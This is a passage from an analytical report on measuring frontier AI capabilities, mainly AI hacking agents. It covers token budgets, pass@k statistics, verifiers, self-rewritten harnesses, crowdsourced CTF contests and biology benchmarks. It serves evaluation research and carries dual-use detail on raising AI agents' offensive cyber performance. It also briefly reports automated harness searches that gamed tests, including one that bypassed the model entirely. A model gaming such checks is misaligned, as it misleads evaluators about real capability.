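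Feedback made the most difference on Humanity's Last Exam. Going from the usual budget to the largest added 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without it. The models had no tools on this test, so they had few other ways to discover mistakes. Feedback also helped significantly on SWE-Bench Pro, but less. On the other three benchmarks, it had no significant effect on whether the model eventually succeeded.

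Without feedback, most attempts ended long before the tokens ran out. On every benchmark except TerminalBench, the software stopped at least 92% of attempts because the model kept giving essentially the same answer. On TerminalBench, about a third ran out of tokens. A curve that levels off therefore doesn't prove that the model has reached its limit, because the agent may have stopped trying anything new in that harness.

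In all the hacking tests, the models received feedback from the software when they completed a task. Real attackers often get a similar signal, but in fields where success can't be checked quickly, results obtained with feedback may overstate what a user could achieve.

Even the scores without feedback are somewhat inflated. McFadyen and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if any of its answers was correct, although a user might not know which one to pick. Counting only the first or last answer lowered the success rate on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often gave a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

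### Reach, reliability and efficiency

Newer models generally gain more from large budgets than older ones do. To find out why, McFadyen and colleagues separated three kinds of improvement:

- reach, the share of tasks a model can solve in at least two attempts;
- reliability, how often it succeeds on the tasks within its reach;
- efficiency, how few output tokens it needs to solve them.

The hacking puzzles show all three. The ten models ranged from OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, to Mythos Preview, released a year later. On a puzzle of average difficulty, the fitted chance that it was within reach was 49 percentage points higher for the newest model than for the oldest. Reliability was 22 points higher. The newest model needed about a quarter as many output tokens as the oldest, and about 40% as many on the 27 puzzles that every model could solve.

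Reach improved on all the other benchmarks, and reliability improved on all but HealthBench. Efficiency results were less consistent, with no clear change on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam. For the most part, newer models used large budgets to solve harder tasks and to succeed more often.

A fixed token cap can therefore hide more of a new model's capability than of an old one's. On the CTFs, newer models gained more from each tenfold increase in tokens once they had started to succeed, and the ranking by gain almost exactly matched the order of release. A developer that reuses last year's budget may get a less accurate estimate than it did last year, even on the same test.

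However, AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite, although it had not yet published the detailed analysis. A higher average score therefore doesn't guarantee that a new model can do everything the previous one could.

### Cost per success

At some point, continuing an attempt costs more than starting again. To find that point, Irregular proposed measuring the cost per success:

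*cost per success* = *total cost of all attempts* / *number of successes*

The total cost includes failed attempts. In the following invented example, an agent makes 100 attempts at a hard task, and tokens cost $1 per million. Every failed attempt uses its whole token budget.

| Cap per attempt | Successes in 100 attempts | Total cost | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million tokens | 1 | $200 | $200 |
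| 5 million tokens | 8 | $487 | $61 |
| 10 million tokens | 20 | $917 | $46 |
| 20 million tokens | 30 | $1,667 | $56 |
| 50 million tokens | 34 | $3,707 | $109 |

With a very small cap, nearly every attempt runs out of tokens before it can succeed, so the average cost per success includes the cost of many failures. Raising the cap lets more attempts finish. An increase from 5 million to 10 million tokens adds 12 successes for $430, or about $36 each, which lowers the average. An increase from 20 million to 50 million adds only four successes for $2,040, or $510 each. By then, in most of the remaining attempts, the model has made a fatal mistake or reached a problem it can't solve, and the extra tokens only prolong the attempt.

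AISI and Irregular found this fall and rise on their own difficult tasks. They suggest using the lowest point of the curve to choose a budget that shows most of a model's capability without wasting money. In the invented example, though, the agent solves the task in 20% of attempts at the lowest point, 10 million tokens, and in 34% at 50 million. The cheapest cap helps estimate what an attack would cost, but a tester who stops there would underestimate how often a single attempt with a larger budget succeeds.

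## Repeated attempts with a way to check success

When continuing an attempt is no longer worthwhile, a user can start a new one. The software picks each token partly at random, so a new attempt with the same setup can take a different route and succeed where the last one failed. The user then has to work out which attempt succeeded.

### From one attempt to many

In this section, *p* stands for the chance that one attempt at a given task succeeds. An attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so

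*pass@k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If each attempt starts from the same state and carries nothing over from the others, a model that succeeds 2% of the time has an 18% chance of at least one success in ten attempts and an 87% chance in a hundred. An agent that reads notes on its earlier failures may do better than these figures.

A tester doesn't know *p* and has only *n* recorded runs, of which *c* succeeded. The obvious estimate puts *c*/*n* into the formula in place of *p*. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's coding model Codex, show that this estimate is biased. It comes out too low on average, because the curve flattens as *p* rises: overestimating *p* adds less to the result than underestimating it by the same amount takes away. Their unbiased estimator is the share of all possible groups of *k* runs that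 contain at least one success:

*pass@k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. OpenAI's CTF tests used 16 runs and reported pass@12. If a model solved a puzzle in one of the 16 runs, a random group of 12 includes that run with probability 12/16, so the estimated pass@12 for that puzzle is 75%. Treating 1/16 as the model's true success rate would instead give 1 − (15/16)^12, or about 54%. The single success may have been luck, and the estimator is right only on average over many puzzles.

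Codex solved 28.8% of 164 short programming problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with 100 attempts each. The best temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's choices are, depended on the number of attempts. For one of the smaller Codex models, it was 0.2 for one attempt and 0.8 for 100, where variety matters more. A tester who uses the best temperature for one attempt when making 100 will underestimate how many problems the model can solve.

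### Why an average rate misleads

The formula applies to one task at a time. In each invented example below, a model attempts 100 tasks, and its first-attempt success rate averages 2% across them.

| How the successes are spread | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task has a 2% success rate | 2% | 18% | 87% |
| Ten tasks have a 20% rate, the rest 0% | 2% | 9% | 10% |
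| The model always solves two tasks and never the rest | 2% | 2% | 2% |

Putting the average into the formula gives 87% in all three cases. That is the highest possible figure for this average, and it is correct only when all tasks are equally hard. A tester needs the success rate on each task to predict the effect of more attempts.

Repeated attempts don't help if the model can't do the task with the setup it has. This seems to have been true of GPT-4 Turbo on Naptime's buffer-overflow challenges when it had no tools.

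### The power law in repeated sampling

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, gave models up to 10,000 independent attempts at each of several hundred mathematics and programming problems. They measured coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solves. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults to repair, the coverage of the open-weight model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. The best published system at the time solved 43% with one attempt. But on competitive programming problems, all the models in the small Pythia family stayed at zero even after 10,000 attempts.

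For most models and tasks, coverage roughly followed the curve

*coverage* ≈ exp(−*A* × *k*⁻ᵇ)

where *A* and *b* are positive constants fitted to the data. The logarithm of coverage then shrinks by the same factor with each tenfold increase in attempts. A curve of this form through the two DeepSeek results has *A* ≈ 1.84 and *b* ≈ 0.21. It gives 32% at ten attempts, 50% at a hundred and 65% at a thousand. Brown and colleagues describe the fit as less exact than the laws known for training compute, and it was poor for some formal proofs.

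The power law is surprising because, for a single task with success rate *p* per attempt, the chance that all *k* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)ᵏ, which falls exponentially, much faster than a power law. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found that individual tasks do improve exponentially, and that the power law comes from averaging over tasks, a few of which have extremely low success rates. After *k* attempts, most of the unsolved tasks are those with *p* below about 1/*k*, so the number of such tasks determines how fast the average improves.

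If tasks' success rates per attempt, *p*, are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average chance of failure after *k* attempts is 1/(*k* + 1), or 9% after ten attempts and 1% after a hundred. By comparison, a task with a 50% success rate has less than a 0.1% chance of remaining unsolved after ten. More generally, Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law in *k* only if the density of tasks follows a power law near *p* = 0.

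The exponent *b* therefore depends on the test set as well as the model. Removing a few nearly impossible tasks can change it, and a curve fitted to one set of puzzles is a poor predictor of success on another set, let alone in real attacks.

Testers would still like to predict success over a thousand attempts from a few dozen, but the unbiased estimator needs at least *k* runs per task. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, warn against extending a fitted power law. The points on the curve all come from the same runs, so they aren't independent, and the power law may appear only at values of *k* larger than the tester has tried. Their method estimates how success rates are distributed across tasks and uses most of the runs on the hardest ones, because a task with a success rate of either 25% or 75% will almost certainly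 be solved within a thousand attempts.

With 10,000 runs shared across the test set, the new method's predictions followed the true curve far better than the older methods' did. But the new method describes the success rates with a beta distribution, a smooth curve between 0 and 1 that doesn't allow for tasks the model can never do. This implies that enough attempts will solve every task, so as attempts increase, the method will eventually overestimate a model on a test that includes impossible tasks.

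### What a zero before release means

If a model fails a task in all *n* runs, its true success rate may still be well above zero. The chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that the failures don't rule out at 95% confidence:

*p*max = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For ten runs, the limit is 26%. The table gives the limit for several numbers of runs. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) collected some of these run counts from published hacking tests for *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*.

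| Runs, all failures | Highest rate not ruled out | A test with this many attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | *Cybench* |
| 10 | 26% | UK and US government tests of OpenAI's o1 |
| 16 | 17% | OpenAI's tests of o3 |
| 30 | 9.5% | Anthropic's tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| 100 | 3.0% | |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | |

A rate of 26% would be a serious capability. Someone who made ten more attempts would succeed at least once with 95% probability.

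The true rate could be anywhere below this limit, and may well be zero. Failures on other tasks lower the limit only for the average success rate across tasks. If a model fails ten times at each of 50 tasks, its average success rate is probably below 0.6%, but its rate on any one of those tasks could be as high as 26%. Wei and colleagues recommend that testers keep adding attempts until the score stops rising, and that they show it has stopped. Even this wouldn't reveal a task that the model solves once in 10,000 attempts.

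### Why repeated attempts need a verifier

To benefit from a high pass@k, a user needs a verifier, which is a way to check whether an attempt succeeded. Without a good one, much of the gain disappears. A version of Codex solved 37.7% of its problems with one attempt, and 77.5% when the best of 100 attempts was chosen by testing the finished programs. Choosing the program to which the model had given the highest average probability instead produced a score of 44.5%.

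Brown and colleagues found a wider gap on mathematical word problems. The coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 82.9% at 100 attempts to 98.4% at 10,000. The researchers tried to pick out the right answers by majority vote and with a second model trained to score them, but the best of these methods improved only from 40.5% to 41.4% over the same range. A majority vote cannot select a right answer that the model gives only rarely.

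Verifiers also make mistakes. Let *T* be the chance that the verifier accepts a right result and *F* the chance that it accepts a wrong one, which is a false positive. If the user repeats the task until the verifier accepts something, the chance that the accepted result is right is

*pT* / [*pT* + (1 − *p*)*F*]

The number of attempts doesn't appear in this formula, so more attempts can't raise the figure. At a success rate of 2%, a verifier that accepts every correct result and 1% of incorrect ones leaves the user with a correct result 67% of the time. If it accepts 5% of incorrect ones, the figure drops to 29%. A verifier good enough for easy tasks can be nearly useless on hard ones, where repeated attempts would otherwise help most.

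Running the verifier several times and taking the majority verdict can lower the share of accepted answers that are right. In an invented example from *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), the model is right 40% of the time, and the verifier accepts 90% of right answers however often it checks them. Of the wrong answers, 60% have a 75% chance of being accepted on each check, and the other 40% have a 5% chance. With a single check, 56% of accepted answers are right. With many checks, the majority verdict accepts all of the first group of wrong answers and almost none of the second, and the figure falls to 50%.

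Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the effect on programming exercises. They used each exercise's original tests as the verifier and a fuller set of hidden tests to check which accepted programs worked. Weaker models produced more false positives, and some couldn't have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts.

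When the researchers subtracted a penalty for each false positive, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and for some weak models it was zero. If no program has passed after several attempts, the exercise is usually hard, so the next program to pass is more likely to be wrong. The study tested models from 2024 or earlier on short exercises, and stronger models or better tests would move the limit.

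Faulty verifiers distort test scores too. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that could give different results for the same program. If a test wrongly passes a program one time in 50, a model that never solves the problem still has an 87% chance of appearing to solve it within 100 attempts. A verifier that rejects correct answers harms the user less, because the user can usually make more attempts until one passes.

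These problems affect hacking less because success is easy to check. Wei and colleagues add that the possible profit can justify paying for many failed attempts.

### Targets that remember a failure

Some targets allow only one real attempt. Wei and colleagues call a task non-stateful if the attacker can reset it or work on identical copies of it, as when examining a program on one's own computer. A stateful target keeps a record of what has happened to it. For example, a login page may lock an account after several wrong passwords, and a network may block the address an attack came from. Wei and colleagues set *k* to 1 for stateful targets.

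Many real cases fall between these extremes, because a failed attempt might go unnoticed. Suppose that each failure has a probability *d* of shutting the attacker out for good. Every attempt then succeeds with probability *p*, ends the attack with probability (1 − *p*)*d*, or leaves things as they were. The chance of ever succeeding is

*p* / [*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*]

If each attempt has a 2% chance of success (*p*) and each failure carries a 10% chance of being shut out, the attacker has a 17% chance of eventually succeeding, even with unlimited attempts. If the target never shut the attacker out, a hundred attempts would give an 87% chance of at least one success.

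Test environments usually reset between attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts on The Last Ones, which implies a 97% chance of at least one success in ten attempts, but only if a real network would give the attacker ten clean starts. Pass@1 is a better guide to an attack on a live network with alert defenders, while pass@k is a better guide to a search for flaws in software that the attacker can copy. An attack may involve both situations. Wei and colleagues note that an attacker can build a copy of the target to practice on, and then needs only one success on the real target.

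### Searches for unknown flaws

Anyone can restart a search for flaws in source code. In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, security researcher Heelan (2025) describes using OpenAI's o3 to look for flaws in ksmbd, a component of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. He gave the model code and a prompt, with no tools or harness, and ran the same query 100 times.

His first experiment used a flaw he had already found by hand. He gave o3 about 3,300 lines of code and told it which type of memory error to look for. He reports that in 100 runs, o3 found the flaw in 8, reported no flaw in 66, and raised false alarms in 28. These counts add up to 102, so at least one must be slightly off or overlap another. About one in five of the flaws o3 reported was the real one.

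A tester who made only ten runs would have had a 43% chance of seeing no success. The comparison with other models is less certain than it looks. Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the flaw in 3 of 100 runs and Claude Sonnet 3.5 found it in none, but 100 failures don't rule out a true success rate of 3%.

When Heelan then increased the input to about 12,000 lines of code, o3 found the known flaw in only 1 of 100 runs. In the output of the other runs, however, he found a report of a similar, previously unknown flaw. Simon Willison, who wrote the program Heelan used to send the queries, counts this as one success in 100 runs. Heelan put the ratio of useful reports to noise at about 1 to 50.

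He gives no cost in dollars, but each run had about 27,000 tokens of input in the first experiment and 100,000 in the second, or 2.7 million and 10 million tokens per 100 runs. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, the input for 100 runs of the second experiment would cost $100, and the model's output would add to that. The verifier, an expert reading the reports, probably cost more.

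Heelan also used his expertise to choose the component, supply background on how it worked and name the type of flaw. One reader objected that the new flaw closely resembled the one he was testing with, and that Heelan had discovered it himself by sorting through wrong answers. Heelan replied that a model can produce 99% nonsense and still be useful if something filters its output. The result shows that o3 could find such a flaw with an expert's help, but not how often a less skilled user would have recognised it.

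In 2026, Anthropic reported a larger search of the OpenBSD operating system with Mythos Preview, this time in a harness. About a thousand runs cost less than $20,000 in total, an average of under $20 each. They found one critical flaw and several dozen other issues, at a few hundred dollars per finding. The run that found the critical flaw cost under $50, but Anthropic warned that nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. If the runs examined different parts of the system, as they normally would in a search, one success in a thousand understates the chance that a run will find the flaw when it looks in the right place.

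## How users search for better setups

After release, thousands of people try new setups, and only one of them has to find an improvement that the testers missed. If one team has a 5% chance of finding a particular improvement, a hundred teams working independently have a 99% chance that at least one finds it. Real teams copy each other's ideas, so their searches overlap and the true figure is lower. But copying also lets everyone use a better setup once one user publishes it.

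Users also have more varied expertise than a small team, and many have a reason to keep trying. Contestants want a high rank, and companies pay outsiders who report flaws in their software. Criminals can earn much more, and Wei and colleagues cite an estimate that ransomware victims pay attackers over a billion dollars a year.

### Five ways to improve an agent for under $36

In May 2025, Wei and colleagues, from Princeton and other institutions, measured how much a user could improve a hacking agent with very little money. They ran Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a mid-sized open-weight model, in an existing harness for capture-the-flag (CTF) hacking puzzles. They removed ten puzzles from the InterCode-CTF benchmark that the agent couldn't solve for technical reasons, and split the rest into 54 for practice and 36 for the final test. When limited to 20 rounds of action and result, the agent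 solved an average of 58% of the test puzzles per attempt.

The researchers then compared five ways to improve the agent, each with a budget of eight hours on one H100, a chip for running large AI models. Eight hours cost less than $36. They allowed no help from experts or stronger models, so the agent could learn only from its own attempts and from whether it had found the flag.

| Means | What changes | Needs access to the weights? | Needs a target that restarts? |
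|---|---|---|---|
| More attempts | The agent tries each puzzle up to 33 times | No | Yes |
| More rounds | Each attempt can last longer | No | No |
| Prompt refinement | The model writes advice for its next attempt | No | Yes |
| Self-training | The model trains on its own successful runs | Yes, or a fine-tuning service | No, but needs practice tasks |
| Workflow refinement | The model rewrites the harness's control loop | No | No, but needs practice tasks |

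Longer attempts helped mainly on the easy puzzles. When the limit rose from 10 to 30 rounds, average failures fell from 18.7 to 15.1 on the test set, but only from 38.0 to 37.5 out of 40 on *Cybench* and from 194.9 to 193.2 out of 200 on a set of university-level puzzles. The agent often got stuck. In one run with a 60-round limit, it repeated the same output from the fifth round to the end. Some newer models make better use of long attempts. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that most models stopped gaining on *Cybench* within about 50 tool calls, but DeepSeek V4 Flash was still solving additional tasks after 800.

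In prompt refinement, the model reads the record of its latest failure and writes advice on what to stop doing and what to try instead, which the harness adds to the next prompt. Wei and colleagues rated this the most effective of the five methods, but its lead over plain repetition was small. Prompt refinement left 8.0 puzzles unsolved after five tries and 6.7 after ten, compared with 8.9 and 7.0 for repetition.

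For self-training, the team fine-tuned the model on 33 successful runs from the practice puzzles. They report that five passes through this data improved its test scores, but their own count of failures did not fall. It was 16.2 before training, 16.8 after five passes and 16.6 after ten. After ten passes, the agent also got stuck repeating itself twice as often. Self-training changes the model's weights, so any gain from it wouldn't count as headroom.

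In workflow refinement, the model writes new versions of the code that controls each round, and the harness scores them on the practice puzzles. Two iterations reduced failures from 16.2 to 13.2, and nine iterations reduced them to 13.4. Part of the benefit came from eliminating badly formatted output, which had caused about three failures per run. Each iteration takes about two GPU-hours, so the budget allows only about three iterations. But the improved code can help on the first attempt at a new target, which matters when only one attempt is possible.

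### What the 40% gain consists of

The best result within the budget was more than 40% above the baseline in relative terms, up from 58% of puzzles solved to more than 81%. This compares a single attempt with the best of many. Ten plain attempts already solved about 81% of the puzzles, so repetition alone can explain nearly all of a 40% gain. A tester who reported pass@10 would have seen a gain of about 40% without refining anything. An attacker with only one chance at a target couldn't get that gain by repeating attempts.

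The result comes from one model and 36 puzzles. Each puzzle is worth 2.8 percentage points, more than the difference between prompt refinement and repetition. The puzzles are also easy. Palisade's agent solved over 90% of a similar selection with GPT-4o alone in 2024, and *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) cites evidence that leading models now exceed 80% even on *Cybench*. A model that already solves most of a test can't gain as many percentage points, and Qwen's poor results on harder sets give little reason to expect the same gain on those either.

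The study could also understate what users can do, because Wei and colleagues used simple methods. They point out that real attackers could add web browsing or study the failures themselves.

### Models that redesign their own harness

By 2026, several research groups had automated the search for better harnesses. *Meta-Harness* (2026) describes a typical method, in which a coding agent reads the code, scores and run records of earlier harnesses, then writes new harnesses. The model inside the harness stays fixed.

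No one appears to have directly replicated the 2025 experiment on stronger models. The closest equivalent is *CyberEvolver* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested four larger open-weight models on CTFs, penetration tests and tasks based on known vulnerabilities. Each agent started with a deliberately minimal harness. When it failed, the model diagnosed the attempt and rewrote parts of the harness for that target. The researchers compared up to 16 such attempts with 16 attempts in the original harness.

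Going from four plain attempts to 16 added only 1.4 percentage points on average. Rewriting the harness added 13.6 points over the 16 plain attempts, with 17.5% fewer tokens. These gains ranged from 5.0 points (two tasks out of 40) to 39.3 points (13 out of 33). On the university-level CTFs, Kimi-K2.5 rose from 39.6% to 54.7%, while the better of two expert-designed harnesses reached 42.2% with four attempts.

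This is much stronger evidence for refinement than the Qwen experiment gave. The reason may be that Fan and colleagues let the model change the whole harness instead of just the prompt, or that their minimal harness left more to repair. They tested neither Qwen2.5 nor InterCode-CTF, so their results can't separate these explanations from the effect of stronger models. All their targets gave a clear signal of success, and they didn't study whether a harness rewritten for one target helps on another.

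*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that, outside hacking, redesigning a harness automatically often did no better than making repeated attempts. The study tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and a smaller GPT-5.4 model on 89 command-line tasks, with the same budget for each method. When a test identified correct solutions, five plain attempts solved an average of 82.0% of the tasks. A search for one harness to use on all tasks solved 79.0% at some point. The harness the search chose solved only 69.7% per attempt, compared with 67.6% for the original. On tasks kept out of the search, both harnesses averaged 63.2%.

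The same team got very different results on ARC-AGI-3, where the agent could redesign its harness separately for each game. Claude Opus 4.8's score rose from 43.3% to 77.5% with the same limit on actions. Wang and colleagues suggest that redesign works better here because the games are hard and unfamiliar and give detailed feedback. A long hacking task may also be hard and unfamiliar, but it doesn't give detailed feedback if the target reveals little about why an attempt failed.

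*TTHE* (2026) also reports a large advantage for redesign. On BIRD, a test of database questions, a fixed harness scored 12%, repeated attempts with a majority vote scored 16%, and harness evolution scored 50%. However, a vote is a much weaker way to choose an answer than the tests Wang and colleagues used with repeated sampling. Across six benchmarks, *HarnessFlow* (2026) gained an average of 10.9 points over a plain harness, but its search needs an automatic grader.

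Some of these gains are weak evidence of the model's capability. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (Ding, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examined 21 cases in which an automatic search had clearly raised the score on the tasks it used. On average, it attributed 54% of the gain to exploiting peculiarities of the test and 14% to extra computation. In one case, a small model's score on a household game rose to 100% because the search had written a program that played the game without calling the model. Fitting a harness to one target is less of a drawback for attackers, who may care only about that target, but the resulting score still can't be credited to the model.

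A better harness can also make a rare success more common without letting the model do anything new. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2026) tested this by comparing old and optimised harnesses over many attempts at each task. On LawBench, a legal classification test, the optimised harness scored 25 points higher than the old one with one attempt, but only 3 points higher with 64. Most of the gain came from tasks that the model could already solve occasionally.

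Their tests with tools also produced a counterexample. One question was about the producer of the film *Blow Out*. In all 128 attempts, the original harness repeated the question as its second search query and never found the right article. The optimised harness searched for the person named in the first article, found the right article in 125 of 128 attempts, and answered correctly in 122. More attempts can reveal the rare successes on LawBench, but no reasonable number of attempts with the original harness would have shown that the model could answer the film question.

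### Palisade's open competitions

Palisade tried to find better setups by inviting outsiders to compete. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) reports the results of two contests held in March 2025 with the training company Hack The Box. The total prize money was $7,500.

In the first contest, *AI vs. Humans*, teams had 48 hours for 20 challenges. All involved cryptography or reverse engineering, and teams could solve them on their own computers. Palisade had chosen the difficulty so that its ReAct&Plan agent would solve about half. Four of the seven AI agents solved 19. The highest-ranked agent, CAI, came from a security startup and finished 20th of 403 teams.

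The second contest, *Cyber Apocalypse*, had 62 more varied challenges and 8,129 registered human teams. CAI solved 20 challenges and came 859th.

| Contest | CAI's result | Rank among all registered teams | Rank among teams that solved something |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI vs. Humans* | 19 of 20 | Top 5% | Top 13% |
| *Cyber Apocalypse* | 20 of 62 | About top 10% | About top 21% |

Palisade's headline figures use all registered teams, although more than half solved nothing in either contest. The last column is therefore a better comparison with people who seriously took part, though that group still includes beginners.

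If Palisade had been the only tester, its score would have badly understated what AI agents could do. Its ReAct&Plan agent, which had done so well on InterCode-CTF, solved 14 challenges in the first contest but only 2 in the second. Palisade's best agent in the second contest, based on Claude Code, solved 5. Petrov and Volkov explain that their harness wasn't designed to interact with other machines, which about two-thirds of the challenges required.

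More work on a harness didn't always produce a better score. CAI's developers spent about 500 hours on theirs, while another entrant spent 17 hours adapting EnIGMA and Claude Code. Both solved 19 of the 20 challenges in the first contest, as did Palisade, which used Claude Code with a prompt for CTFs. The challenges were too easy to separate these entrants, so the extra work on CAI may still have helped in the second contest.

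These contests measured complete systems. Palisade didn't require everyone to use the same model, and no developer had published a pre-release estimate for the same challenges. The scores show that outside teams built strong agents, but not how far a better setup could raise any one model above its developer's estimate. An organiser could measure this by having every team use the same model, recording the tokens each team used, and running the developer's original setup on the same tasks.

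### GPT-5 in live contests

Later in 2025, Palisade entered GPT-5 in three established contests with almost no setup. Staff pasted challenges into ChatGPT with a short prompt or used the coding agent Codex (Reworr, Petrov and Volkov, 2025, *GPT-5 at CTFs*). When ChatGPT gave a wrong solution, they showed it the error message, and it corrected the mistake. The organisers had written the challenges for these events, so GPT-5 could not have memorised published solutions.

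| Contest | GPT-5's place | Share of teams it beat |
|---|---|---|
| ASIS CTF qualifier | 25th of 368 | 93% |
| corCTF | 49th of 474 | 90% |
| snakeCTF qualifier | 43rd of 518 | 92% |

GPT-5 solved only ten challenges across all three contests, but it beat about 90% of the teams because most of them solved very few. A team can rank high in such a contest while failing most of the challenges, so GPT-5's rank doesn't show that it could do 90% of what the best human teams can.

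Solving times are also hard to compare. GPT-5 Pro, a version of GPT-5 that uses more computation, solved one cryptography challenge in 35 minutes. The fastest human team took 25 minutes, and the median was nearly six hours. But Reworr and colleagues counted from when the challenge was published, so teams could have spent part of that time asleep or on other challenges. Some human teams may also have used AI. At another event, Palisade's staff saw at least a quarter of participants using it.

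The results show that ordinary customers could get useful hacking help from GPT-5 without a specialised harness, though a human still relayed tasks and errors to it in ChatGPT, providing some of the feedback a harness would. But OpenAI's testers had also given the model tools and repeated attempts. Without a comparison on the same challenges, GPT-5's contest ranks can't show whether those tests missed anything.

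### Bounties and in-house testing

Petrov and Volkov propose complementing in-house work with elicitation bounties, which would pay outsiders for getting the best performance from a model on a set of tasks. A bounty costs the organiser little because participants bear most of the expense. If CAI's team had won the entire $7,500, it would have earned $15 for each hour it spent on its harness. Such low pay may help explain why Palisade had difficulty recruiting participants. It invited nine security startups, three research groups and two leading AI developers, but only one research group and one developer accepted. CAI's startup and three individuals volunteered without an invitation.

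An open contest can produce results in days, but this depends on earlier work. At 40 hours a week, CAI's 500 hours are more than 12 weeks of work for one person. A developer can't count on volunteers having suitable harnesses ready for a new kind of task, whereas its own staff can start whenever a model is available.

Secrecy is a larger obstacle before release. A developer may not want outsiders to see an unreleased model, and giving the public a helpful-only version would remove the safeguards that the tests are meant to inform. In-house staff can use that version, set a large budget and keep failed attempts for later analysis. A closed bounty for vetted teams would be a compromise, but it would exclude many of the people whose different ideas make an open bounty useful. Open bounties are therefore better suited to updating an estimate after release.

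A harness that wins a bounty may help attackers as well as testers, especially if its builder publishes it to gain recognition. The organiser could require private submissions and publish only the scores, but the results would then be harder for outsiders to check. In-house testing carries less of this risk, but researchers also publish such methods without a bounty. Fan and colleagues released their system while warning that it could lower the cost of unauthorised attacks. Wei and colleagues judged that the value of better risk assessments outweighed their system's potential for misuse.

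## Biology, persuasion and AI research

A hacking agent can learn within seconds whether an attempt worked. In a biology laboratory, finding out can take days, and in persuasion it depends on whether a person has changed their mind. A computer can quickly check some AI research work, but other work needs an expert's judgment. If better setups help mainly by letting a model learn from quick and certain feedback, they should help less in these fields than in hacking. However, there is much less evidence for these fields than for hacking, and few experiments compare the same model in two setups.

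### Biology tests on a computer

LAB-Bench, a biology test from 2024, has multiple-choice questions about research papers, databases, laboratory protocols and DNA sequences. Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026) followed it with *LABBench2*, which has more than 1,900 harder and more realistic tasks. They ran leading models both without tools and with web search and code execution.

Tools raised scores substantially on questions that required finding a particular paper, patent or clinical trial, and on tasks that required exact work with DNA sequences. They also narrowed the gap between models' scores on the sequence tasks. They helped much less on tasks that used scientific databases, which remained among the hardest. Models with web search often found the right paper but still failed to read the answer from a figure or supplementary file.

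*EMBL AI Librarian* (2026) reports LAB-Bench scores for GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 with and without a tool that searches the life-science literature for an agent. In the clearest case, one model's accuracy on sequence questions rose from 52.5% to 63.8% with the tool, mostly because the model answered more of them. It declined to answer 15% of the questions without the tool and 1.2% with it, while its accuracy on the questions it answered rose only from about 62% to about 65%. On database questions, the tool lowered the two models' accuracy by 2.3 and 1.3 points. The baseline scores come from the full benchmark and the scores with the tool from the roughly 80% that is public, so the sets of questions may differ slightly.

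*The limits of bio-molecular modeling with large language models* (2026) reports a similar result for DeepSeek-v3.1 and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Without tools, the models made extreme errors when predicting numbers but lost only a little accuracy when choosing between categories. In these tests, tools helped most when the model lacked a fact or couldn't do a calculation reliably.

Developers can measure this kind of gain before release. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a hazard assessment of a model called CWM, gives results on LAB-Bench's literature questions with and without a search tool. The tool raised scores sharply, but it contained every paper the questions drew on. Most users face a harder search, so testers could have a better setup than users for this skill.

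Evidence about purpose-built biology harnesses is harder to interpret. Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) report in *ToolUniverse* that an agent did better with their library of scientific tools, which had grown to more than 2,700 tools by July 2026, than without it. But *A Self-Evolving Agentic System for Automated Generation and Execution of Biological Protocols* (2026) reports that a specialised system, ProtoPilot, scored 63.2% on a 125-question test of finding errors in laboratory protocols. Gemini 3 Pro with tools scored 62.0%, a difference of less than two questions.

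Many published comparisons can't isolate the harness's contribution because they also change the model. For example, *Speak to a Protein* (2025) lists scores on 50 data-analysis tasks of 78.5% for its own agent with GPT-5.4 and 65.3% for Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6.

Long tasks have received the least attention, although harnesses and token budgets mattered most on such tasks in hacking. In *BixBench3*, Koch, Wassie and colleagues (2026) gave agents the raw data from published studies and asked them to carry out whole analyses. Agents averaged 0.36 on tasks with less than 100 gigabytes of data and 0.10 on larger ones. They averaged 0.36 on analyses of one or two steps and 0.24 on longer ones. These differences show that agents struggle with large studies, but they don't show whether a better harness would help.

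### From test scores to help in a laboratory

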